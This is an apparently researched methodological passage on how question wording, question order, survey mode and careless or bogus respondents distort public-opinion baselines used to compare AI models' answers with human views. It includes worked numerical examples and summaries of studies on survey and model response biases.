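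In the last two designs, raters applied each label more often when it was their first task. The researchers suggest that the raters were tired by the second batch. An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues found a larger effect. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came after the one about offensive language. In 2024, Beck and colleagues reported that raters' judgements also changed with the order in which they saw the tweets.

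These differences had a modest effect on models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each design and tested every version on labels from all five. For offensive language, the version trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77%, compared with 79 to 80% for the others. Models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from other designs.

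### When the level moves but the direction holds

Wording does not make every conclusion from a poll unreliable. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys about AI, all based on probability samples. Every one found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied a great deal:

| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Positive |
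|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned or more excited, with a middle option | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |

In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle option. Among people who picked a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's, so the middle option can't simply have drawn equal proportions from both sides. The questions also differ in meaning, since someone can be worried about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. Some of the gap may also come from the three months between the surveys or from the different samples, because this was not a split-sample experiment.

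These polls are a more reliable guide to the public's overall leaning than to how far a model is from it. An evaluator could safely conclude from them that a model with mostly positive views of AI differs from the American public. But a model that gives 20% positive answers is more positive than the public by Pew's question and less positive by Quinnipiac's, so even the direction of its error depends on the wording.

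Changes in wording can also distort comparisons over time. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Roser notes that the 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the new wording may account for some of the change.

### What the corrections remove

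Pollsters try to catch bad questions by pretesting them on a few people. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to think aloud while answering, or to repeat the question in their own words. A dozen interviews may reveal that people take "AI system" to include a spam filter, or can't recall the information a question asks for. Pretesting removes misunderstandings, but a dozen people are too few to detect a 5-point shift in the answers. It also can't settle the choice between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", because both are clear.

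Random order stops the sequence from consistently favouring one item. Averaging the two halves of the Gallup poll gives Clinton 53.5% and Gore 64%, a gap of 10.5 points. That figure is fair to both men, but it combines answers given first with answers given second, so it still includes the influence of the other question. A pollster who wants to remove that influence can use only each person's first answer, but this discards half the data. In rating work, random order spreads the effect of tiredness evenly over the items, which makes comparisons between them fair. If tired raters apply fewer labels, though, the overall share of items labelled will still be too low.

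Split samples measure the effect of wording without removing it, and they need many respondents. With 500 respondents in each half and opinion evenly divided, the difference between the halves has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/500), or 3.2 points, so an effect smaller than about 6 points would be hard to tell from chance. A test this size would easily detect the welfare effect but could miss the smaller differences between Kern and colleagues' designs.

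Pollsters can report results for several wordings as a range. This avoids the false precision of a single figure, although the range depends on which wordings they include. It also makes sense only if the wordings are meant to measure the same thing. For example, a question about help for the poor in general is the wrong one for an evaluator who wants to know what people think of cash benefits.

To correct for agreement bias, pollsters can give each half of the sample one of two opposite statements and average the results. In the crime experiment, 60% of one half blamed individuals by agreeing with one statement, and 43% of the other half did so by disagreeing with the opposite statement, for an average of 51.5%. The bias cancels out if it is equally strong for both statements. Asking people to choose between the two causes avoids the problem altogether, and survey guidelines recommend this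 over agree/disagree questions, as Braun (2025) notes in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*.

### Does identical text make the measurement identical?

Evaluators usually give a model the same question that people answered, as Santurkar and colleagues did with OpinionQA. This stops the evaluator from choosing a prompt that flatters the model, but the two measurements are equivalent only if the text affects people and models in the same way.

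In an early test, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and varied the order of the options. All the models had a substantial bias, measured by how much more often than chance they chose the option labelled A, and some small ones chose almost nothing else. When the researchers averaged over all the orders, models without instruction training spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Even for GPT-4, the answers were closer to the census results than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

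Evenly split answers distort comparisons between groups. A model that splits every yes-or-no question 50/50 is 5 points from a group that splits 55/45 and 30 points from one that splits 80/20. It seems to share the first group's opinions even though it has none. Santurkar and colleagues found that models without instruction training were closest to groups such as political moderates and people on low incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups' answers were the most evenly spread.

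Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether nine models reacted as people do to changes such as replacing "forbid" with "not allow". The models mostly did not, but they did react to typing errors. Both studies' findings about particular models are now out of date.

Newer models follow the content of a question much more reliably. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They varied the form of the question and asked for free-form sentences, a yes or no, or a letter standing for a statement. For nearly every pair of methods, the median correlation between a model's judgements of the stories under the two methods was at least 0.90.

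The exception was negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies, compared with 3% for plain questions. The meaning of "yes" after a negative question also varies by language, so an evaluator who scores only the first word of replies to a translated survey may record the opposite of the model's answer.

A high correlation between answers to two wordings does not rule out a change in level. If rewording a question lowers a model's answer on every story by 20 points, the two sets of answers still correlate perfectly. Huang and colleagues found that all eight models leaned towards "no" in all six languages, by an average of 11 points. They defined this lean as half the difference between opposite wordings, so models condemned an act about 22 points less often when asked "Was it wrong?" than when asked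 "Was it right?" Some of that gap may be reasonable, since an act can be neither right nor wrong.

People lean the other way. By the same definition, the crime experiment shows a lean of 8.5 points towards agreeing. Suppose people and a model are both evenly split on whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable, and each has its typical lean:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to "Is it acceptable?" | 58.5% | 39% |
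| Yes to "Is it unacceptable?" | 58.5% | 39% |
| Acceptable, averaged over both wordings | 50% | 50% |

When a model and the public agree completely and are given identical text, either question still shows a gap of 19.5 points between them. The size of the gap is only illustrative, because the two leans come from different topics. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", so an evaluator can't correct for the lean by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

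Biases towards options in particular positions have shrunk in some models but not disappeared. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025), Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier found that all nine models they tested favoured the last option. Huang and colleagues' models preferred the second of two statements by only 5 points on average, so an undecided model would choose it 55% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found that order and labels mostly had small effects. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which favoured the last-listed option by up to 23 points in yes-or-no answers but the first-listed by up to 16 when it restated its view freely.

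Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, report much larger effects for Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They measured how often a model gave its most common answer to a question across different versions of the prompt. For opinion questions, this share was 93% when they replaced words with near-synonyms but only 33% when they reordered the options. For factual questions, it was 49% after reordering. A model that always picked the same position would get 25% on a four-option question if every option appeared equally often in each position.

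Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from how evaluators read its answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same test questions in 12 prompt formats. On one science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities it gave the options. The standard deviation across formats was 28 points, and it fell to half a point when another model read the full replies and judged whether they were correct. Opinion questions have no correct answers, but sorting free replies into the options, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did, should remove some of the same error.

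### When the same change has opposite effects

The most direct comparison of people and models is a rating study, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026). Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, labeled the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment under 12 task designs. Asking for both labels together instead of separately lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7. An evaluator who made this change for both people and models would shift the gap between their rates by 8.7 points, even though both would still be doing the same task.

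Task design affected the models' labels more than people's. The share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across the models' designs and 3.3 across the human ones. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is rough because the two sets of designs differed, with the models sometimes receiving six tweets at once. The wording stayed constant throughout, and changing it might have added more variation.

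Repeating the same test doesn't reveal this problem. A model given the same task three times agreed closely with itself (a median kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the task design changed. The margin of error for the share of offensive tweets grew from the usual 1.5 points to 11.1 once the researchers included the choice of design. They conclude that pretesting a task on people can't replace testing it on the model. Presenting tweets in batches even had opposite effects on different models, raising the share labelled hate speech for three and lowering it for four.

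Question order also complicates the comparison, because models usually get each question in a fresh conversation, while people answered it in the middle of a long questionnaire. People's answers may therefore contain order effects, like the one in the Clinton–Gore poll, that are absent from the model's answers. But giving the model the whole questionnaire can't be assumed to reproduce those effects, because earlier answers affect models in their own way. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed the first answer of 22 open models to "yes" or "no" and measured how their answer to a related question changed. For example, "Is chess a sport?" was followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The first answer shifted the second in every model, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one.

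Those shifts need not resemble people's. In an affordable-housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that swapping the order of questions about nearby and distant housing changed the estimates from four models but had no detectable effect on people. The researchers didn't test the difference between people and models directly, so this is only suggestive. In human surveys, the share of people who give different answers to two questions is nearly the same in either order (22.1% and 22.5% in the Clinton–Gore poll). Kang used this pattern as a stricter test, but the small Qwen model in the test gave almost the same answer every time on 17 of 18 question pairs, which left too little variation to say whether it followed the pattern. Older models had the opposite problem, spreading their answers too evenly to represent a public.

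It is often impractical to match the human and model versions of a task exactly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave people and models the same short descriptions to rate, but told the models to reply with only a number and didn't tell them how many descriptions would follow. It also had only the models repeat the task with the scale labels reversed, to offset position bias.

A better approach is to give people and models the same small set of versions, with opposite wordings and different option orders, and to report the gap between people and models for each version as well as the average. Evaluators who collect their own baseline can do this by splitting their sample across the versions. Those who rely on an existing poll usually have human answers to only one wording. They can still vary the version they give the model to measure how much of the score depends on the model's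 habits, but the baseline will still include the effect of the poll's wording on people.

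## Does the way a question is delivered matter?

People may answer a question worded the same way differently when an interviewer reads it aloud than when they read it on a screen. Pollsters call the means of delivery the survey mode. The main modes are face-to-face interviews, telephone interviews, and web and paper questionnaires. A mode effect is a change in answers that the mode causes.

An interviewer can explain a question and encourage people to keep going, but people may also care what the interviewer thinks of them. This leads to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression or avoid disapproval. For example, people overstate how much they give to charity and understate how much they drink. They have less reason to do either when they fill in a web form alone.

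How quickly people answer also matters. On the phone, they may hurry to avoid keeping the interviewer waiting, while on the web they can take their time or rush unobserved. People who read a list of options favour the first ones, while people who hear it tend to favour the last, which is the easiest to remember.

### Pew's comparison of telephone and web

In the summer of 2014, Pew Research Center took the members of its American Trends Panel who normally answered online and randomly assigned them to a telephone interview or the usual web questionnaire. About 1,500 people completed each version. *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) reports that answers to 60 questions differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, ranging from 0 to 18. Some of this is chance, since two groups of this size would differ by about 1.5 points on average on an evenly split question even if the way it was delivered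 had no effect. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Talk to neighbours at least a few times a week | 58% | 47% |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
| Lacked money for food in the past year | 20% | 28% |

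In every row, the telephone answers were more likely to please or reassure an interviewer. But a question's topic alone does not reliably predict whether the way it is delivered will change the answers. Reports of personal happiness and volunteering did not differ significantly, and neither did most answers about religion.

Asking a question by phone rather than on the web can also shift different groups' answers in opposite directions. White respondents were more likely on the phone than on the web to say that Black people face a lot of discrimination (50% against 37%), while Black respondents were less likely to say so (71% against 86%). Pew suggests that people in both groups may have moderated their views to keep the conversation comfortable.

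Pew could not tell which answers were more accurate. Earlier research on questions whose true answers are known generally finds that people answer more accurately when they fill in the questionnaire themselves, so an evaluator who wants people's private opinions should probably prefer web surveys. OpinionQA has this advantage because its polls come from the same panel, whose members mostly answer online.

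Other experiments also show that mode effects are common but usually modest. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright (2026), in *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, reviewed 90 experiments with 4,113 estimates and found that most effects were below 0.2 standard deviations. Large effects were more common when only one of the modes involved an interviewer, when people heard the question in one mode and read it in the other, and on sensitive topics. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small by the usual convention, but on an evenly split yes-or-no question, where the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, it equals 10 points, which is a lot when measuring how far a model is from the public.

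Video interviews seem to affect people's answers in much the same way as in-person interviews. *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement* (Wright, Tomova and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,692 people in England aged 20 to 40 who had been assigned to a web questionnaire, a video interview or an in-person interview. Web respondents reported worse health, lower life satisfaction and more money trouble than people who were interviewed, though no effect reached 0.3 standard deviations. Answers differed less between the two kinds of interview. Interviewers had people answer some of the most sensitive questions privately on a computer, which may have kept the differences small.

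### Surveys that changed mode

When a long-running survey changes mode, its results can jump even if nobody has changed their mind. In Pew's telephone polls between 2009 and 2014, the share of Americans who said gays and lesbians faced a lot of discrimination stayed just under two thirds. When Pew asked on the web, the share was 48%, which would have looked like a sharp fall if Pew hadn't interviewed a comparable group by phone at the same time.

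Pew Research Center made a similar check in 2020, before moving the US part of its Global Attitudes Survey from phone to web. *Examining how survey mode affects Americans’ views of international affairs* reports that, of 78 opinion questions asked both ways, 57 had at least one answer that differed by 4 points or more, and 19 had one that differed by 10 or more. Many of these differences were in how strongly people held a view. Web respondents were 14 points more likely to have "not too much confidence" in China's president, Xi Jinping, but 7 points less likely to have none at all. When Pew merged the four options into two, the difference shrank to 7 points. An evaluator who uses the Wasserstein distance on all four options will therefore pick up mode effects on strength of opinion that disappear in a simple split between confidence and no confidence.

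Evidence from people who switch modes within a panel is weaker. Kocar and Biddle (2020), in *Panel mixed-mode effects*, followed members of an Australian panel and found only limited effects, including some tendency to choose the last option and some social desirability bias. But just 127 members had switched between phone and web, too few to detect small effects, and they weren't randomly assigned to switch.

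The largest recent change is in the European Social Survey, which interviewed people only face to face from 2002 to 2018. *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) reports that 28 of the 31 countries expected in the latest round are using both face-to-face interviews and web or paper questionnaires, with about half the respondents assigned to each. From the next round, every country will use only questionnaires. *You Get How You Ask For* (Verdoes) analysed 96 questions from more than 15,000 people in the first 13 countries. On average, answers differed significantly between people who were interviewed and people who filled in a questionnaire, and the topics with the largest differences varied from country to country.

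### When a mode effect looks like a difference in values

International surveys often use different modes in different countries. In the European Social Survey's tenth round, during the pandemic, nine countries used questionnaires and 22 used face-to-face interviews (European Social Survey, 2024). Pew's Global Attitudes Survey has combined online answers from the United States with telephone and face-to-face interviews elsewhere. Its US data for spring 2025 came from a separate study, the National Public Opinion Reference Survey (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2025). In that study's 2026 edition, people could answer on the web, on paper or by calling an interviewer (Pew Research Center, *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement*, 2026).

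Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of adults privately believe that grown-up children have a duty to look after their ageing parents. Country A uses a web questionnaire and gets 60%. In country B, interviewers visit people at home, and another 6% of people say yes because it sounds better, so the survey gets 66%. A model's answer is 60% yes for both countries.

| | Country A (web) | Country B (face to face) |
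|---|---|---|
| Private opinion | 60% | 60% |
| Survey result | 60% | 66% |
| Model's answer | 60% | 60% |
| Measured similarity | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The evaluator concludes that the model reflects A's values better than B's, although it matches both equally well. A significance test won't reveal the mistake, because with 1,000 respondents per country, the 6-point gap between the surveys is nearly three times its standard error and therefore statistically significant. If the developer trains the model on B's survey to close the gap, the model will learn the answer people give to a visitor. The error can also hide a real difference, since a model that answered 66% would appear to match B perfectly.

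An effect of this size is realistic. In a randomised experiment in 2017, Pew Research Center found that 20% of Americans interviewed online said their finances were in poor shape, compared with 14% of those interviewed by phone. An evaluator can't rely on such errors cancelling out over many questions, because similarity scores treat a 6-point gap the same in either direction. If a model matches people's private opinions, every mode effect lowers its score.

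Mode also affects how many people give no opinion. Pew's telephone interviewers accepted "don't know" as an answer, while web respondents could only skip the question. On views of NATO, the share without an answer was 16 points lower online, while the favourable share was 5 points higher and the unfavourable share 10 points higher. Evaluators usually drop non-answers and rescale the rest. If the phone result had been 50% favourable and 30% unfavourable, the favourable baseline after rescaling would be 62.5%. Adding the web differences gives 55% and 40%, which lowers the rescaled favourable baseline to 57.9%, a drop of almost 5 points.

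A model receives a question as text, with all the options in view and no interviewer, which most resembles a web questionnaire. Even without an interviewer, its answers can lean towards what is socially approved. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1-mini, all now old, answer ten questions from a US election study as simulated respondents. The models chose socially approved options more often than the real respondents had, possibly because developers train models not to express prejudice.

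When a model replies with a paragraph, someone has to sort it into one of the survey's options, much as an interviewer does with a spoken reply. Comparing the paragraph's content with what people say is harder, because people's replies depend on whether they speak or type. Kimova, Hagan and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in response characteristics between telephone- and web-survey modes*, asked people in Britain, France and Germany how to improve democracy. The difference was largest in Britain, where typed answers contained about a third less information than spoken ones, by a measure that gives rare words more weight. Some evaluators also rewrite World Values Survey questions so that models will answer them, which changes the wording as well as the mode.

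### AI interviewers

Researchers have begun to use chatbots and AI voice systems as interviewers, which creates a mode between a human-led interview and a web form. The AI asks follow-up questions as a person would, but no human is listening at the time.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or an AI one. The interviewers asked about times when the students had needed help with their studies. Students in the AI group typed about 65% more text in total, because the AI asked more than twice as many questions in a similar time. Individual answers were longer with human interviewers, though that difference could be due to chance. Only students in the AI group skipped questions, perhaps because they felt less pressure to answer or because they faced too many questions. Answers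 were about equally specific, but with so few students the study could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The AI interviewer was a small open model with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current models.

Guven and colleagues did not measure candour, and more text does not necessarily mean more disclosure. Other recent work doesn't settle the matter. *Disclose with Care* compared privacy controls among 188 people, but a chatbot interviewed all of them. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) planned to test whether people report more authentic opinions by text chat than by voice, but did not carry out the analysis.

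The best indirect evidence about AI interviewers comes from older automated systems, such as recorded telephone questionnaires. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people are more candid with these systems than with human interviewers. The same may be true of AI interviewers, but evaluators shouldn't assume so, especially for questions about AI, since people might soften their criticism of chatbots when a chatbot is asking.

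### Correcting for mode

The simplest correction is to use one mode for everyone. The European Social Survey did this for its first nine rounds, and Gallup has kept asking some of its long-running questions by telephone to keep its trends comparable. This prevents a change of mode from looking like a change of opinion, but any bias in the chosen mode remains. The people willing to answer in that mode may also become less representative over time, as *Survey Statistics* (2026) points out about Gallup's telephone polls. The same mode can also bias answers differently in different groups. If the topics with the largest mode effects differ between countries, as Verdoes found, using face-to-face interviews everywhere could still distort comparisons between them.

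A bridging sample measures the mode effect directly. The pollster runs the old and new modes over the same period, randomly assigns people to one or the other, and uses the difference between the groups to make the two sets of answers comparable. If the pollster in country B in the example asked the question both ways and found a 6-point difference, the evaluator could subtract it and get the right answer. But this takes many respondents. As in a split-sample test of wording, 500 people in each group leave a margin of error of about 6 points, which is as large as the effect. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,000 people per mode.

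Evaluators who can't afford a bridging sample can look up past estimates in the searchable mode effects database that Tomova and colleagues built from their review. Those estimates are better for checking how sensitive a result is than for correcting it, because mode effects vary with the question, the modes and the population. Even the average effect from the same survey can be wrong for a subgroup. When Pew asked about discrimination against Black people, the overall telephone figure was 10 points higher than the web figure. Among Black respondents, the telephone figure was 71% and the web figure was 86%. Subtracting 10 points from their telephone figure would give 61%, increasing the error from 15 points to 25.

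For sensitive topics, pollsters can make the question less direct. They can ask what other people think, which lets respondents express a view without saying it is theirs, but some respondents will report what they really believe about others. Pollsters can also run a list experiment, in which half the sample sees four harmless statements and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone says only how many they agree with, and the difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody reveals their own view, but the estimate is imprecise. With 500 people in each half, its standard error is about 7 points if half the people agree with each statement, compared with 1.6 points for a direct question to all 1,000.

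Asking indirectly doesn't reliably reduce models' bias towards socially approved answers. When Chapala and colleagues changed only the wording, asking for a simulated person's view in the third person, the bias shrank for two of the three models. Most of the gains from their other prompt changes were not consistent across questions. An evaluator who asks people indirectly can't assume that the same wording will reduce a model's bias by the same amount.

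### Mode also affects who answers

All these corrections are harder when the mode affects who takes part. In Pew's 2014 experiment, 36% of daily internet users in the web group said they used the internet constantly, compared with 28% in the phone group. Although Pew had assigned the modes at random, the web group also contained more heavy social media users (40% against 30%), according to answers people had given months earlier. Among people with similar social media habits, the gap was 5 points, so about 5 of the 8 points came from how people answered and the other 3 from who responded.

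When respondents choose their own mode, the two are even harder to separate. Wright and colleagues explain that limiting the comparison to web respondents can create false relationships. Suppose people choose the web either because they are good with computers or because they are rarely at home for an interviewer. Web respondents who are bad with computers will then mostly be people who are rarely at home, so the two traits will appear related in this group even if they are unrelated in the population.

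Some researchers therefore assign the mode only after people have agreed to take part, or interview people in person and soon afterwards have them fill in the same questions alone. The European Social Survey considers both designs somewhat artificial and difficult to explain to respondents. People who are asked twice may also remember their first answers.

An evaluator who knew exactly how telephone and web answers differ would still have to choose which to compare with a model's answers to a prompt. Self-completed questionnaires are the most sensible default for opinions, because they present the question in the way most similar to a prompt and people probably answer them more candidly. But no survey mode is known to affect people as a prompt affects a model. An evaluator could use the latest round of the European Social Survey, which includes both face-to-face interviews and self-completed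 questionnaires, to test how much the choice matters. Its organisers planned to release the first data in November 2026 and the rest in April 2027, with both modes in each release. The evaluator could score every model against the face-to-face half and the self-completed half in each country. If the models' ranking changes from one half to the other, the evaluator shouldn't treat it as a ranking of how well the models reflect people's values.

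## What do careless and AI-written answers do to a baseline?

People who understand a question can still give an answer that has little to do with what they think. Some click through a survey as fast as they can, and others have a chatbot write their answers. In both cases the pollster receives a complete questionnaire that looks much like any other.

### Why people answer carelessly

Answering well takes effort, and people with little reason to make it often settle for an answer that is good enough. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick called this satisficing, borrowing Herbert Simon's term for decisions in general. In the mild form, people go through all four steps of answering but rush each one, for example by taking the first option that seems reasonable. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgement and choose something that looks plausible, such as the same point on the scale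 for every item.

Krosnick argued that people satisfice more when the task is harder, when they are less able to do it and when they are less motivated. Rating work can be bad in all three ways. A rater might be judging the two-hundredth chatbot reply of the day against a page of definitions in a second language, for a fixed fee per reply. (Attentive people who have no opinion can also answer almost at random, which is a separate problem.)

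Pollsters look for signs of satisficing, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Finishing far faster than most people | The person reads quickly or has answered similar questions before |
| Identical answers down a list | The items really do deserve the same rating |
| Agreeing with two opposite statements | Both contain some truth |
| Often picking the first option | The first option happened to be right several times |

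### What random answers do to the results

Suppose a share s of respondents choose at random among k options, while everyone else answers truthfully. If the true share for an option is p, the survey will on average show

observed share = (1 − s) × p + s/k

Random answers pull every result towards an even split, so they don't cancel out. The pull is strongest for views that almost nobody or almost everybody holds. The table gives results for yes-or-no questions, and its last column shows what happens if the careless respondents always say yes.

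| True share saying yes | Careless respondents | Observed, if they answer at random | Observed, if they always say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 6.8% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 84% |

In the first row, carelessness makes a rare view look three to six times as common as it is. The last row matters more for comparisons with a model. If 80% of the public says yes, a model that says yes half the time is 30 points away from the public. When a fifth of respondents answer at random, that model appears to be only 24 points away, and a model that matches the public perfectly appears to be 6 points off. The perfect match would then rank below a model that says yes 70% of the time, which is 10 points off but appears to be 4.

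An evaluator who knew s could reverse the formula. If the observed share is 74% and s is 20%, the true share is (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8, or 80%. But the evaluator would also need to know how the careless people answer. If they always say yes and the evaluator assumes they answer at random, the correction lowers the 11.8% in the first row to 7.6%, which is still almost four times the true figure.

Careless people can do more damage in rating work than in a survey because they finish more items than careful raters. If 10% of raters are careless and each completes three times as many items as a careful rater, they supply 25% of the ratings. With three ratings per item, 58% of items would have at least one careless rating (1 − 0.75³).

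### Bogus respondents

Real careless respondents don't usually answer at random. In Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online samples. They counted people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, gave several written answers that didn't fit the questions, or approved of everything they were asked about. The table shows how common bogus respondents were and how removing them changed the share who said the country was heading in the right direction.

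| Sample | Bogus | Right direction, everyone | Right direction, bogus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing platform | 7% | 37% | 33% |
| Opt-in panel 1 | 6% | 39% | 37% |
| Opt-in panel 2 | 4% | 37% | 35% |
| Opt-in panel 3 | 6% | 38% | 36% |
| Address-recruited panel 1 | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Address-recruited panel 2 | 1% | 31% | 31% |

If the bogus respondents on the crowdsourcing platform (7% of the sample) had answered at random, they would have raised the result by only about 1 point. To raise it by 4 points, roughly nine in ten of them must have given the positive answer. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question, apparently thinking they were doing market research. Overall, 78% of bogus respondents approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare.

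The argument is slightly circular, because approving of everything was one criterion for counting a respondent as bogus. But when Kennedy and colleagues excluded the people who approved of everything, 80% of those who had taken the survey more than once still approved of the health care law, compared with about half the public. Of the same repeat takers, 42% had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin, compared with about 9% of Americans in high-quality polls. Bogus respondents made little difference on questions with no obviously positive answer, such as party affiliation.

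Baselines for judging chatbots include many questions with a positive answer, such as whether a reply is helpful or acceptable. If 65% of the public finds a reply acceptable and 7% of respondents approve of everything, the survey will show 67.5%. The error is small for one reply, but it goes in the same direction for every reply and favours models that approve too readily.

The error is much larger in some groups. Of the respondents Pew flagged as bogus, 30% said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. One reason may be that the survey asked about Hispanic identity in a separate yes-or-no question, to which someone answering at random will say yes half the time. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an opt-in survey that asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who said they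 were Hispanic, 24% said yes, as did 12% of those under 30, though the true share rounds to zero. The formula implies that about a quarter of the respondents who said they were Hispanic were careless if careless respondents always say yes, and nearly half if they answer at random.

In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center asked its probability panel the identically worded question and got 3%. If 3% is right, the opt-in poll would still get 20% if only about 18% of the respondents who said they were under 30 agreed with every statement they were shown. An evaluator who used that poll as a baseline would have concluded that a model which firmly rejects Holocaust denial does not match the views of young Americans.

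Many bogus respondents seem to be people who take surveys for a living. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) describes work by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch. Litman's team showed pictures of objects to workers on Amazon's MTurk who had a record of giving bad data. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, 96% of these workers gave the Indian name. The team also interviewed workers who had looked like bots by video and found real people, who often spoke little English. It also found Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale.

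### What screening removes

The usual defence is to find careless respondents and delete their answers. An attention check, or trap question, tells people to give a particular answer, and the pollster removes those who give another. Pew's trap question read, in part, "If you are paying attention, please choose Silver below." A timing check removes people who finish implausibly fast. Pew found that 84% of bogus respondents passed the trap question and 87% passed the timing check. People who make money from surveys have a reason to learn to recognise trap questions. After Pew applied both checks, 3 to 7% of the opt-in and crowdsourced interviews were still bogus.

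When Pew asked people to write what they would like to see elected leaders in Washington get done, some respondents, nearly all from the crowdsourcing platform, pasted in text from the web. Two thirds of the copied answers came from biographies of George Washington, which were the top search engine results for the question.

Pollsters can also hide a false option in a real question. The research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos did this in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey of 2,015 US adults in October 2026. They included an invented AI service in the list of services people might have used, where a few careless people can multiply the apparent number of users of an unpopular product. Before delivering the data, Ipsos removes anyone who picked the invented service, so other researchers can't use the data to check how many people were removed or how they answered the other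 questions. Epoch AI's documentation originally said that nobody had picked the service, but the organisation corrected this on 1 December. The item catches everyone who ticks the whole list, but a person who ticks one service out of ten at random has a 90% chance of passing.

Stricter checks catch more careless respondents, but also more careful ones. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tried 12 AI-detection tests on 211 people whom research assistants surveyed in person. Some of the tests flagged more than 16% of them. If 6% of a sample is bogus, and a check catches 90% of the bogus respondents and 16% of the genuine ones, nearly three quarters of the respondents it removes will be genuine.

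In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a 2026 psychology study, one check removed 14% of the sample. The researchers asked 509 people from a CloudResearch panel to type the word "fiSH" exactly as shown, and dropped the 69 who got it wrong or left it blank. Phones that autocorrect capital letters could have caused some of the errors. At the end, the researchers asked people whether their data should be included in the analysis, and nobody said no.

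Excluding people who fail an attention check biases a result in the same way as nonresponse if their opinions differ from those of the people who pass. Suppose 30% of the population reads the survey's language with difficulty. Half of them find a chatbot's reply acceptable, compared with 70% of everyone else, so the true figure is 64%. If 25% of these readers fail the check and only 5% of the others do, excluding everyone who fails raises the result to 64.9%. A 10% share of random answers, which the check was meant to remove, would have lowered the result to 62.6%, so the exclusions cause an error almost two thirds as large (0.9 points compared with 1.4).

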